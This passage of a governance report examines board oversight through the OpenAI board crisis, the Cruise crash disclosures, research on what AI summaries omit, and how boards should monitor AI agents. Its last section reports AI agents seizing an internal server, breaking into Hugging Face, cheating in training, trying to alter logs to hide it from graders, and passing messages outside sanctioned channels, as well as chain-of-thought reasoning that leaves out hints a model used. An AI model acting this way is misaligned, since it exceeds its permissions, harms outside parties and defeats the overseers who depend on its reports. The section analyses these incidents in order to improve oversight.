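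The summary does not list the statements that the former directors considered false, or give WilmerHale's view of each. So outsiders know that the distrust was genuine, but not whether it was justified. After the review, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". The full report might show how WilmerHale assessed what they said.

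### What witnesses have since said under oath

More evidence came from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who accused Altman and others in 2024 of betraying the non-profit mission. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, testified in October 2025. The independent directors had asked him for a memo, and he wrote 52 pages accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever acknowledged that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved.

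The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" and that he had at times been deceptive with her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). McCauley was "cautiously optimistic" when she joined the board in 2018 (The Mendocino Voice, 2026), but she said that over the years "smaller interactions gave me real doubt" about whether she could trust Altman (Courthouse News). Toner testified that OpenAI gave safety less priority once it included a for-profit company.

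Musk's lawyers used this testimony to attack Altman's credibility when they cross-examined him, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). In the most widely shared exhibit, a text exchange during his brief removal, Altman asked Murati whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). They were discussing the crisis that followed his dismissal, so the texts do not help establish what the directors had known or what he had told them before it.

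Sworn testimony deserves more weight than a podcast, because a witness who lies can face prosecution. Several people who worked closely with Altman have now described a similar pattern under oath. But their accounts are not independent, since Sutskever's memo relied heavily on Murati's material and the directors relied on the memo. Murati and Sutskever have also founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. But those claims concerned the company's mission and money, and the court did not have to decide whether Altman had misled his board.

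OpenAI's safety panel could have sent the board a short, easily checked list of each new model or major feature, with its release date, the date of the panel's decision and the name of the person who recorded that decision. The directors would have seen that two approvals were missing without deciding whether they trusted Altman. Such a list would also protect an honest chief executive, who could use it to show when the board learned of a release. It would have helped less with the complaint that Altman told different people different things, which a routine report is unlikely to capture.

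### How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

The facts of the Cruise crash are much less disputed, because cameras on the car recorded it. Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, and General Motors (GM) owned about 79% of it. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a person driving a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped.

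The car then started moving again. Cruise later explained that the car had classified the frontal collision as a side impact. Its software treated the event as a minor collision, after which the car was supposed to pull over and clear the road. That is sensible after a scrape between two vehicles, but here the pedestrian was trapped underneath. The car drove forward about 20 feet, at around seven miles an hour, and stopped when it detected interference with a tyre. The software would otherwise have let it continue for up to 100 feet, or one block, in search of a safe place to stop.

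Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told the authorities. Cruise (2024) published the report by filing it with one of its regulators, the California Public Utilities Commission. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. The table shows how Cruise learned of the dragging on 3 October and what it did with the information that day.

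| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 a.m. | The full 45-second video becomes available, but the system notifies nobody |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineering director, Matt Wood, reports in a chat channel with 77 employees that the car seems to have moved with the pedestrian underneath |
| 6:25 a.m. | The chief operating officer messages six other senior leaders, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, about the crash |
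| 6:28 a.m. | A link to the full video appears in the chat channel |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and decide not to correct the company's public statement |
| 10:30 a.m. | Staff brief the federal road-safety regulator and do not mention the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | Staff brief California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and do not mention the dragging |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends the full video to the federal regulator |
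| 2:37 p.m. | A paralegal files the first written report with the federal regulator, without the dragging |

### Why the regulators received an incomplete account

More than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging before the briefings. But Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, who was there to speak for the company at the DMV meeting, said he still didn't know about it when the meeting ended.

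Senior leaders had instead spent the night trying to correct early news stories that blamed the Cruise car for the collision and left out the Nissan. They succeeded in telling everyone about the Nissan. But Cruise's communications staff also kept telling reporters that its car had come to a complete stop "immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", hours after the staff knew that it had moved again.

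Cruise planned to play the full video for the regulators and answer any questions, an approach employees described as letting the video speak for itself. In a preparatory meeting, a senior Cruise lawyer called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team wrote an answer in case the federal regulator asked about it. But a poor internet connection kept freezing the video, so the regulators probably did not see the movement. They did not ask about it, and nobody from Cruise raised it.

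The meeting may have left them with a false impression as well as an incomplete one. Someone remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move a car with a pedestrian underneath, and nobody from Cruise added that its car had done so. Witnesses disagree about whether Wood or a regulator made the remark first, and it was probably about the rescue.

The DMV maintains that Cruise showed it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and one Cruise employee remembered the meeting the same way. A search of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that Wood had played the full video, but that connection problems had probably kept the DMV from seeing the dragging. It also considered the question irrelevant, because nobody had told the DMV about the dragging in words. City officials responsible for transport, police and the fire service saw the full video the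 same day without technical trouble, and Cruise's employees said they discussed the dragging with those officials.

A poor connection cannot explain why the written reports left out the dragging. The federal regulator asked for details from before, during and after a crash, but Cruise's first report ended with the collision. The paralegal who drafted it said he did not know about the dragging, and the managers who were supposed to approve the draft did not add it. When a second report was due on 10 October, he asked colleagues for any updates, particularly on the pedestrian's condition. One replied, "Unfortunately no", meaning that he had no medical news. The paralegal took this to mean that there were no updates of any kind, and said so in the report.

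The second report would probably have been incomplete even without this misunderstanding. Cruise had known about the dragging before it filed the first report, so the dragging was not new information by 10 October. A report that lists only changes will keep repeating an earlier omission. The insurer's board paper could have the same problem, because its language model starts from the previous month's version. Cruise included the dragging in a third report on 3 November, after GM had urged it to.

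Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It did not find that the evidence reviewed so far established an intent to mislead regulators. That conclusion is limited because the firm's clients were Cruise and GM and it did not interview the regulators. Some employees also recalled that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging, although most of these accounts were second-hand.

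The software engineer Dan Luu, who condensed the report, argues that Cruise behaved normally for a technology company and was probably more open than most large ones. If he is right, that is a reason for boards to worry more, because technology companies increasingly operate systems that can injure people.

### What the boards of Cruise and GM were told

Nobody has published an account of what the directors of Cruise or GM heard in the three weeks between the crash and 24 October, when the DMV suspended Cruise's permit. Quinn Emanuel addressed its report to both companies and gave both boards spoken updates during its review, but these came after the suspension. Smith (2024), a specialist in the law of driverless cars, notes in the comment *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report omits GM's internal discussions and almost all of Cruise's dealings with GM.

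GM's directors could at least have learned of the dragging from *Forbes*, which reported on 6 October that a local politician said the car had dragged the woman for 20 feet. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired Cruise's board, so GM also had a direct way to ask. According to Fortune (2024), GM had largely let Cruise run independently, despite close communication with its leaders. None of this establishes what either board knew, and it would be unfair to assume that the directors were ignorant or complicit.

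A better report could have briefly told the directors that the car had stopped and then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, that other Cruise cars ran similar software, and that management had decided to keep them on the road. That decision probably mattered most to a board. At 12:40 p.m. on 3 October, engineers had asked whether to ground the fleet until they could improve how its cars detected people close to or beneath them. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event.

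The overall record was good, since this was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. But hardly any of those miles could have involved a person trapped under a car, so they were weak evidence of how the software would respond. The claims agent's low average error rate hid its mistakes on flood claims in the same way. Directors who had all three facts might still have agreed with Vogt, but they could have questioned his reasoning. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November to change the software.

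### What the crash cost Cruise

Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2024 that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had also opened investigations. The penalties that followed were small for a company of this size:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, in June 2024
- $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator, in September 2024
- a criminal fine of $500,000, in November 2024

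Cruise paid the criminal fine under an agreement with the Justice Department in which it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. That admission is hard to reconcile with the view of the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which had inferred good faith mainly from Cruise's attempts to show the video. The prosecutors concentrated on the written report, for which Cruise had no technical excuse.

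Losing the permit hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. Vogt resigned in November 2023, and GM changed Cruise's board, replaced nearly all of its management and cut almost a quarter of its nearly 4,000 jobs. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, and moved the remaining work into its own driver-assistance programme. GM said its reasons were growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the crash was not the only cause.

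### Why each case needed a different remedy

The three companies are a biased sample, because they attracted attention only after something had gone badly wrong. Other boards may have had the same gaps and been lucky. Comparing the three still helps in deciding what to fix, because each board or regulator lacked information for a different reason.

| | Boeing | OpenAI | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
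| Who lacked the information | The board, allegedly | The board, according to former directors | Regulators; what the boards knew is not public |
| Why | No regular channel for safety reports | A disputed account from the chief executive | An account of the crash that ended too early |
| How firmly established | Allegations that never went to trial | Contested, with sworn testimony from several witnesses | Documented, and partly admitted by the company |
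| What would have helped | A standing safety report | Records that came from someone else | A complete account, in words, at the first briefing |

A missing channel is probably the easiest of these problems for directors to find. They can read the agendas of the past 12 meetings and count how often they list the risk that could kill someone or close the company. Boeing's directors could have done this without any technical knowledge.

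However carefully directors read the board pack, they cannot learn from it that the chief executive has misled them. They need at least one other source, and it has to be better than those OpenAI's board had. That board relied on what an employee said in a corridor and a long memo of screenshots, some of them unchecked, and it acted without hearing Altman's side. Regular conversations between the independent directors and the head of safety would have given the directors better evidence earlier, and given Altman a fair chance to answer it.

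People who receive an incomplete account may have no reason to suspect it, especially if everything in it is true. A week after its briefing, the DMV addressed this problem by asking Cruise for footage from all nine cameras, starting 60 seconds before the car touched the pedestrian and ending when the police had the car's automated system switched off. A request that sets the start and end in advance leaves the company much less room to decide where its account ends.

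Better software for writing or summarising reports would have made little difference in any of the three cases. Boeing's board had few safety papers to summarise. A tool might have found contradictions in what OpenAI's directors received, but it could not have shown what the safety panel had decided without access to the panel's records. At Cruise, the car's cameras recorded the dragging in full, and that information was lost only when people described the crash to others.

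## What do AI summaries of board papers leave out?

An AI summary of a board pack can leave out the most important fact, as Cruise's staff did when they briefed regulators about the crash. No published experiment appears to have measured what AI tools omit from real board packs, which companies keep confidential. The closest evidence comes from AI summaries of scientific papers, company filings and medical consultations, and from chatbots' answers about the news.

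### Conclusions that lose their limits

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the original scientific texts. They looked for summaries that dropped the number or group a finding applied to, turned a past result into a present fact, or turned a finding into a recommendation. One original text reported that two specific weekly doses of a diabetes drug had controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option".

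Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When ChatGPT-4o summarised them, 65 of its summaries did. The number rose to 80 when the researchers told it not to introduce inaccuracies, and across the models this instruction roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 100 summaries contained a broad conclusion, so the sample may have been too small to establish a difference.

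The researchers also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries, which came from versions of GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek.

An AI summary in a board pack could turn "the claims agent made fewer mistakes than staff in a six-week trial on motor claims" into "the claims agent makes fewer mistakes than staff". A director might then approve the agent for flood claims, even though nobody had tested it on them. Many of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted would do less harm, since a shift from past to present tense often misleads no one. Their experts were also probably more careful than a manager summarising a paper to a deadline.

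### What journalists found in answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the assistants about current affairs and rated the answers. They found a significant problem in 45% of 2,709 answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20%. In 14% of answers, the assistant did not give enough context for a non-expert to understand the matter.

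The 14% figure is the most relevant to a board because it concerns omission. Gemini contributed heavily to the 45% figure. Its answers had significant sourcing problems 72% of the time, often because they named a broadcaster without linking to anything it had published. Such problems are less relevant to a tool that summarises a board pack, because it already has its source. The study did not compare AI answers with human ones, so it does not show how often a journalist's short answer would have lacked context.

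The assistants were improving quickly. In the BBC's tests, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the first round of research, published in February 2025, and the second, a few months later. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) then tested six chatbots, five of them newer, on 2,100 factual questions about that day's BBC news. The best got more than 90% right when they could choose from several answers, but scored 11–13% lower when they had to answer freely. This suggests that newer assistants are good at finding a specific fact, but the study did not test whether they include the context a reader needs.

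### Newer models and company filings

Of the 2026 experiments, *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues) used the documents closest to a board pack: 300 quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls from large American companies. GPT-5.4-mini condensed each document to between 4% and 5% of its length. Two other models then read either the original or the summary and judged whether the company's prospects looked good, bad or neutral.

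For 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls, the summary led to a different judgement from the original. Some of these changes were due to chance, because judgements also changed for 7.0% of filings and 5.7% of calls when the same models reread the original.

A factually correct summary could still change the judgement because it left out caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts. These made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers restored the missing context, the original judgement returned in 37% of the changed cases, compared with 16–19% when they added other facts from the same filing. Asking for a summary that kept the context each point needed reduced the changed judgements from 31.5% to 21.2% for filings, but only from 24.9% to 22.1% for calls.

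The readers in this experiment were small language models and, unlike them, a director who is unsure can telephone the finance director. But the summaries were long by boardroom standards. At 4% of the original length, a 220-page board pack would become about nine pages, while the director who wants 700 pages cut to five for a flight is asking for less than 1%. The experiment suggests that such cuts will often remove the caveats.

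*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse et al., 2026) compared human summaries with those of five AI models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The material included very long documents, groups of related documents and texts in many languages. Readers who did not know who wrote each summary ranked the human one higher in 66–90% of comparisons, depending on the model. They found the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source, but thought GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote more coherently. A director therefore cannot use the quality of a summary's prose to judge how much it leaves out.

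Invented content seems to be a smaller problem than it was. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' answers about cancer research papers with experts'. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented and distorted nothing in 75 answers, but they left things out. The larger models omitted more than the smaller ones.

### Can an AI tool find what is missing?

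In a memorandum for PwC, DeNicola and colleagues suggest that directors use AI to "highlight missing information" in board packs. Experiments suggest that this is one of the harder tasks for AI.

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, lists of numbers and pieces of computer code. They gave 14 models both versions and asked which lines were missing. The best model averaged 71% on F1, a score that falls when a model overlooks a missing line or names one that is still there. Three of the models were also tested on finding foreign lines that the researchers had inserted, and scored at least 86%. They did far worse at finding removed lines, and worse still when fewer lines were missing, as would be the case if one risk were dropped from a list of 50.

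Fu and colleagues suggest that a model has no text to attend to where there is a gap. When they marked each gap with a placeholder, scores rose by 35.7% on average. Nobody can mark the gaps in a real board pack, but ordinary file-comparison software finds every deleted line, so a company doesn't need a language model to see what has changed since last month's risk report.

Finding what a summary has left out is harder, because its wording differs from the original. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied this by having AI check doctors' notes against a transcript of the consultation. The notes came in pairs that differed by one fact, and the AI checker was right if it gave the flawed note a lower score. Guessing would be right half the time. Eight versions of the checker were right in 79–94% of cases when the flaw was a false or altered statement,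 but in only 50–63% when it was an omission.

Changing the wording of the request did not solve the problem. The AI did better when it listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with an omission and raised a false alarm on 6.2% of complete notes. Fox's address is at a firm that evaluates AI systems and could profit from better checks, but the researchers have published their test for others to use. They also cite an earlier study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so this weakness may be particular to machines.

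The table compares the 2025 findings with the later tests.

| Finding in 2025 | Evidence from 2026 | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries drop the limits on a conclusion (Peters and Chin-Yee) | Summaries of company filings lost most of their caveats (Lee and colleagues) | Probably, but the 2025 rates are out of date |
| Experts write more faithful summaries (Peters and Chin-Yee) | Readers rated human summaries as more faithful than those of five newer models (Liu and colleagues) | Yes, for the kinds of text tested |
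| Nearly half of news answers have a significant problem (EBU) | The best chatbots answer most factual questions correctly (Suzgun and colleagues) | Probably too high now, though nobody has retested context |
| Models overlook removed text (Fu and colleagues) | AI checkers do little better than chance on omissions (Fox and colleagues) | Yes, unless the checker works from a list of facts |

### When one summary feeds another

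A fact often passes through several summaries on its way to a director. Suppose the insurer's divisions report 100 material facts. An executive's AI tool condenses the reports, another tool turns the result into a board paper, and a director asks a third for the main points. If each tool keeps 90% of the facts it receives, 90 remain after the first summary, 81 after the second and about 73 after the third. The director never sees the other 27, although no single summary dropped more than 10.

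Different AI tools probably omit some of the same information from board papers, as different models tended to do in the study of cancer research papers. If one tool leaves out a caveat, another may leave it out too. The position of information in a paper can also matter. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes earlier research in which models used information best when it came at the beginning or end of a long text, and worst when it was in the middle.

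If three tools summarise a board pack in sequence and each would drop ten of the original 100 facts, the director receives 90 facts if they would all drop the same ten, but only 70 if they would each drop different ones. Overlap therefore makes a chain of summaries less harmful, but it also makes a second tool a poor check on the first. When two tools summarise the same pack separately and each misses 10% of the facts, only 1% are missing from both summaries if the tools' mistakes are independent. If their mistakes are identical, the full 10% are missing from both, and a director who compares the summaries will be falsely reassured by their agreement. Real tools probably fall between these extremes, since Lee and colleagues found that merging two models' summaries reduced the changed judgements on filings from 31.5% to 25.6%.

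The material each summary is based on also matters. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had AI agents play text games with hidden rules. A single agent played eight times and kept its full history. In another version, eight agents played once each and passed on a note of no more than 300 characters. After eight games, the chain of agents had learned about as much as the single agent had after four. When each agent could read the records of all earlier games before writing its note, the chain recovered 70–82% of the loss in the games where the loss was greatest, even though the notes stayed just as short.

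The percentages may not apply to board papers, because agents in a game are still working out the rules, while the author of a board paper often starts with known facts. But the insurer could easily copy the remedy by having its language model write each complaints paper from the underlying records instead of the previous month's paper, so that a fact left out in September could still appear in October.

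### What a simulated board cannot show

Researchers at INSEAD, a business school in France, and the Wharton School have compared AI with human boards more directly. Stern reports in *Aye robot your new colleagues might be more firmware than flesh*, a column for the Institute of Directors, that six boards of human executives and a seventh of AI chatbots discussed the same business issue from the same agenda. According to INSEAD's page on the resulting article, *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, language models can give informed advice, often beyond what overstretched part-time directors can offer.

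A simulation can test how well a group uses the papers it receives, but not whether those papers are complete, because the researchers chose them. The insurer's weekend calls would be missing from the papers for both kinds of board. The participants also don't have to deal with the consequences of the decision, face shareholders or wonder whether the chief executive is telling them everything. With only one AI board and one business issue, it is hard to separate the effect of AI from the effect of how the researchers set up that board.

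Most evidence from real boardrooms is still about whether directors use AI. The 2026 surveys found that many do, but INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* reports that most directors still see it as peripheral to their work. Neither finding shows whether directors who read AI summaries miss more than those who don't.

### Why a summary may still be worth reading

The experiments compare AI with experts who had read the material properly, but many directors don't read their board papers that way. If they really spend about 65 seconds on each page, they already miss things, and nobody has measured how many. A director could learn more from a summary that keeps 90% of the material facts than from reading the full papers while tired and stopping at page 140. The summary could also help the director decide which 30 pages to read slowly.

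AI is also well suited to comparing papers that different people wrote. In the insurer's October pack, the customer service paper might report fewer complaints while a table in the finance paper, 90 pages later, shows that compensation payments have risen by a fifth. A human reader could easily miss this, particularly if the two papers go to different committees. The tool can compare the two contradictory passages, and Fox and colleagues found that AI checkers were much better at catching false statements than omissions. But the notes in their study were far shorter than a board pack, so a board would still need to test this use on its own papers.

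AI can also search several years of board packs at once. DeNicola and colleagues suggest using it to follow a subject through old packs, which few directors have time to do by hand. It might show that management has promised to finish the same repair "next quarter" in five consecutive papers. Low, a professor quoted by the Singapore university NTU (2026), compares AI to "an ultra-prepared analyst in the boardroom". The comparison is fair if directors remember that the AI is working only from what management wrote.

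### Summarising or asking questions

A director can also give the tool the full pack and ask specific questions, such as "Did the method behind any of these figures change since last month?" The director then decides what matters, and the tool only has to find the passage. Language models are much better at this than at selecting what matters for a summary. Fu and colleagues contrast their results with "needle in a haystack" tests, in which models reliably find one odd sentence in a very long text.

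For the insurer, that question would probably have brought up the note about the new classifier, which the summary had left out. A good tool gives the page number, so the director could then have read the note in the appendix. The question "Is anything important missing?" would have been much less useful, because it doesn't specify what to look for.

However, a director who does not think to ask about flood claims will not learn that complaints about them have doubled, whereas a summary might have mentioned it. It makes sense to use both summaries and questions, starting with a short list of questions that stays the same every month, so that a director's own interests do not decide everything the tool looks for. Neither replaces reading the most important papers, as the judge in the Star case also advised.

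### Testing a tool with known facts

A board does not have to guess how much its summarising tool leaves out. It can commission a test using old board packs:

1. Someone who did not choose the tool selects six packs and lists ten material facts in each, for instance a doubling of flood complaints or a change of supplier. If a pack has too few, that person inserts some.
2. The facts should come from the main text, tables and appendices, and from the middle of the pack as well as the beginning and end.
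3. A member of staff produces the summaries exactly as directors do, with the same tool, request and length.
4. Two people check each summary against the list. They count a fact as present only if a director could understand from the summary why it matters.

The fixed length matters because a tool could otherwise pass by copying most of the pack. The scoring should also be strict. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), a proposed test for AI tools in finance, fails a company profile for completeness if it omits material risks, however well the rest is written.

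Facts already in the packs make the most realistic tests, and with old packs the board knows which facts turned out to matter. But the tool may also have that information if it can search the web or if its training data included later news about the company. Inserted facts avoid this problem, but they are harder to prepare than they look. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts in their medical notes appeared in more than one place. An inserted fact may stand out if it contradicts another page, and it is too easy to find if it appears three times.

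If the tool misses none of the 60 facts, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the same rule of three that applies to a report of no incidents. At that rate, a summary of a pack with 20 material facts would omit one on average. If the tool misses six, the best estimate is 10%, with a plausible range of about 4% to 20%. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater, because ten facts from one pack are not ten independent trials. The company should repeat the test when the supplier changes the model.

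The result means little without a human comparison. The company could give the same packs to a few retired directors, allow them four hours per pack, and ask them for the main points. If they miss 15 of the 60 facts and the tool misses six, the tool is probably worth using. The board should still check which six it missed, because missing six warnings about the same risk is much more dangerous than missing six minor dates.

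## What should a board be told when AI systems act on their own?

The insurer can test its summarising tool by comparing each summary with the original board pack. An AI agent's work often has no original to compare it with, and the main evidence of what happened may be a log that the agent wrote itself. Directors who oversee agents therefore need to know who produced each account of what the agents did, and how quickly it reached someone who could act on it.

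### The agent's account, management's account and outside records

An agent's own account of its actions includes its log, its final message and any summary it writes. Management's account is the board paper, which managers often base on the agent's log, so the two accounts can agree and both be wrong. The best check is a record the agent cannot change, such as the bank's list of payments.

Suppose the insurer's claims agent logs 1,000 refunds in October, while the bank lists 985. An auditor matches the refunds one by one and finds only 960 in both records. The agent logged 40 refunds that the bank never paid, and the bank paid 25 that the agent never logged. These errors partly cancel out in the totals, so a manager who compared only the totals would see a difference of 15 and might attribute it to timing.

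A record is outside an agent's reach only if the agent cannot obtain permission to change it. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents that OpenAI was testing in summer 2026 gained administrator control of an internal software server and held it for more than a week. They may have been able to change anything stored only on that server, whatever permissions OpenAI had meant to give them. The insurer's call recordings are also within an agent's reach, because its complaints agent can delete them.

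Outside records also have limits. The bank's list proves that a customer received £900, but not that the customer was entitled to it, so someone still has to read a sample of the claims.

### How often AI models misreport their work

In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI judged 4.8% of responses from its older model o3 to be deceptive in conversations typical of ordinary ChatGPT use, compared with 2.1% for GPT-5. When OpenAI asked the models about images it had removed, o3 gave confident answers 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

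Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are out of date. But the gap between o3's two results still shows that a model that rarely misleads people in ordinary use may do so most of the time when the task is impossible.

An average over all tasks can therefore hide how often an agent reports failed tasks as completed. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks, completes 900, and claims to have completed half of the other 100. It reports 950 completed tasks, and only about 5% of those claims are false, but the board hears about only 50 of the 100 failures. The insurer could measure this by giving its agent some tasks that cannot succeed, such as a refund to a closed account, and counting how often the agent reports success.

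OpenAI's technical report gives evidence from 2026, but no overall rate. It covers an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved, it found that cheating had become more common as training went on. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, gained access to the original and submitted a copy, and the training process rewarded it.

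The models also sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide the cheating from the automated grader. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive, which is a good reason to store records where an agent cannot edit them. OpenAI found little evidence that the models had tried to mislead human reviewers.

OpenAI noticed much of this because the models had written about it in their chain of thought, the working text that a model produces before it answers or acts. But this text is the agent's own account, and it can be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models hints to the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. A chain of thought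 that describes cheating is strong evidence that the model cheated, but the absence of such a description is only weak evidence that the model was honest.

Few companies run agents under the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. The insurer's claims agent poses less risk, but the insurer would have to test it in its own set-up, because OpenAI's result applies only to OpenAI's set-up.

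### How long it took to tell the people affected

In several incidents in 2026, agents reached systems outside the company running them. In addition to the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI agent was involved in an incident with the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests. Anthropic has since disclosed another case. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) puts the total at four.

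| Incident | Event | Company discovered it | Who learned of it, and when | Time since the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | 9 and 10 days from the start |
| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | 18 June | Not established | The Australian government, on 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's first three test breaches | From April | Not established | The public, on 30 July | At least 91 days for the earliest |

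The last column combines the time a company takes to discover what its agent did with the time it then takes to tell someone. In the Hugging Face case, nearly all of the delay came before discovery, since OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked its agent to the intrusion. Hugging Face had already found the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible.

The 84 days in the Medicare case cannot be divided in this way without knowing when OpenAI discovered the incident. If it found out in September, its monitoring was poor, but if it found out in June, the monitoring worked and someone waited to report it. Directors therefore need the dates of the event, the discovery and each notification.

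### What OpenAI's staff knew before the break-in

OpenAI's nine-day lag starts on the day its agents first compromised Hugging Face's systems. Some of its staff had seen warning signs much earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an internal team sees an agent use an improvised message board, and cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace the activity to agents in a security test |
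| 5 July | Staff find that someone has taken administrator control of an internal server, and take it offline |
| 6 July | OpenAI tells the maker of the server's software about the flaw |
| 7 July | The security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again |
| 11 July | Agents begin to compromise Hugging Face's systems |

OpenAI told Hugging Face 55 days after 26 May and 23 days after the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that, when the June alert came, the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

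The people who investigated the June alert had found the message board. But OpenAI acknowledges that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the message board existed or recognize the significance of the agents' messages. As at Cruise, information inside the company did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

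Management cannot reasonably tell directors about every security alert. The June alert concerned unusual activity inside a research environment, and a large company may receive many like it. The discovery on 5 July was more serious because someone had taken control of a company system and staff already had evidence linking agents to suspicious activity on it. Management then restarted the tests within two days.

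Directors could have received a half-page note on 6 July describing the lost server, the earlier sightings of agents exchanging messages, and the plan to resume. A director without technical knowledge could have asked whether the same agents would run again, and who had checked that they could no longer communicate. The board might still have accepted the restart, since staff had blocked the weaknesses they knew about. But the second question would have been worth asking, because the agents found a new way to exchange messages on 8 July.

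### What the companies' boards heard

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement that its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the incident. The technical report adds that staff reported regularly to executive leadership during the response. Neither statement shows when a director first heard of the break-in, or whether any director knew about the warnings in May and June.

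There also appears to be no public account of what OpenAI's directors learned about the Medicare incident, or what Anthropic's directors learned about its test breaches. Companies seldom publish what their boards hear, so this is weak evidence that management kept the directors uninformed. Without such an account, outsiders can judge how quickly these companies told the public, but not how well their boards oversaw them.

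OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), however, OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the three warnings and everything that happened after OpenAI discovered the problem.

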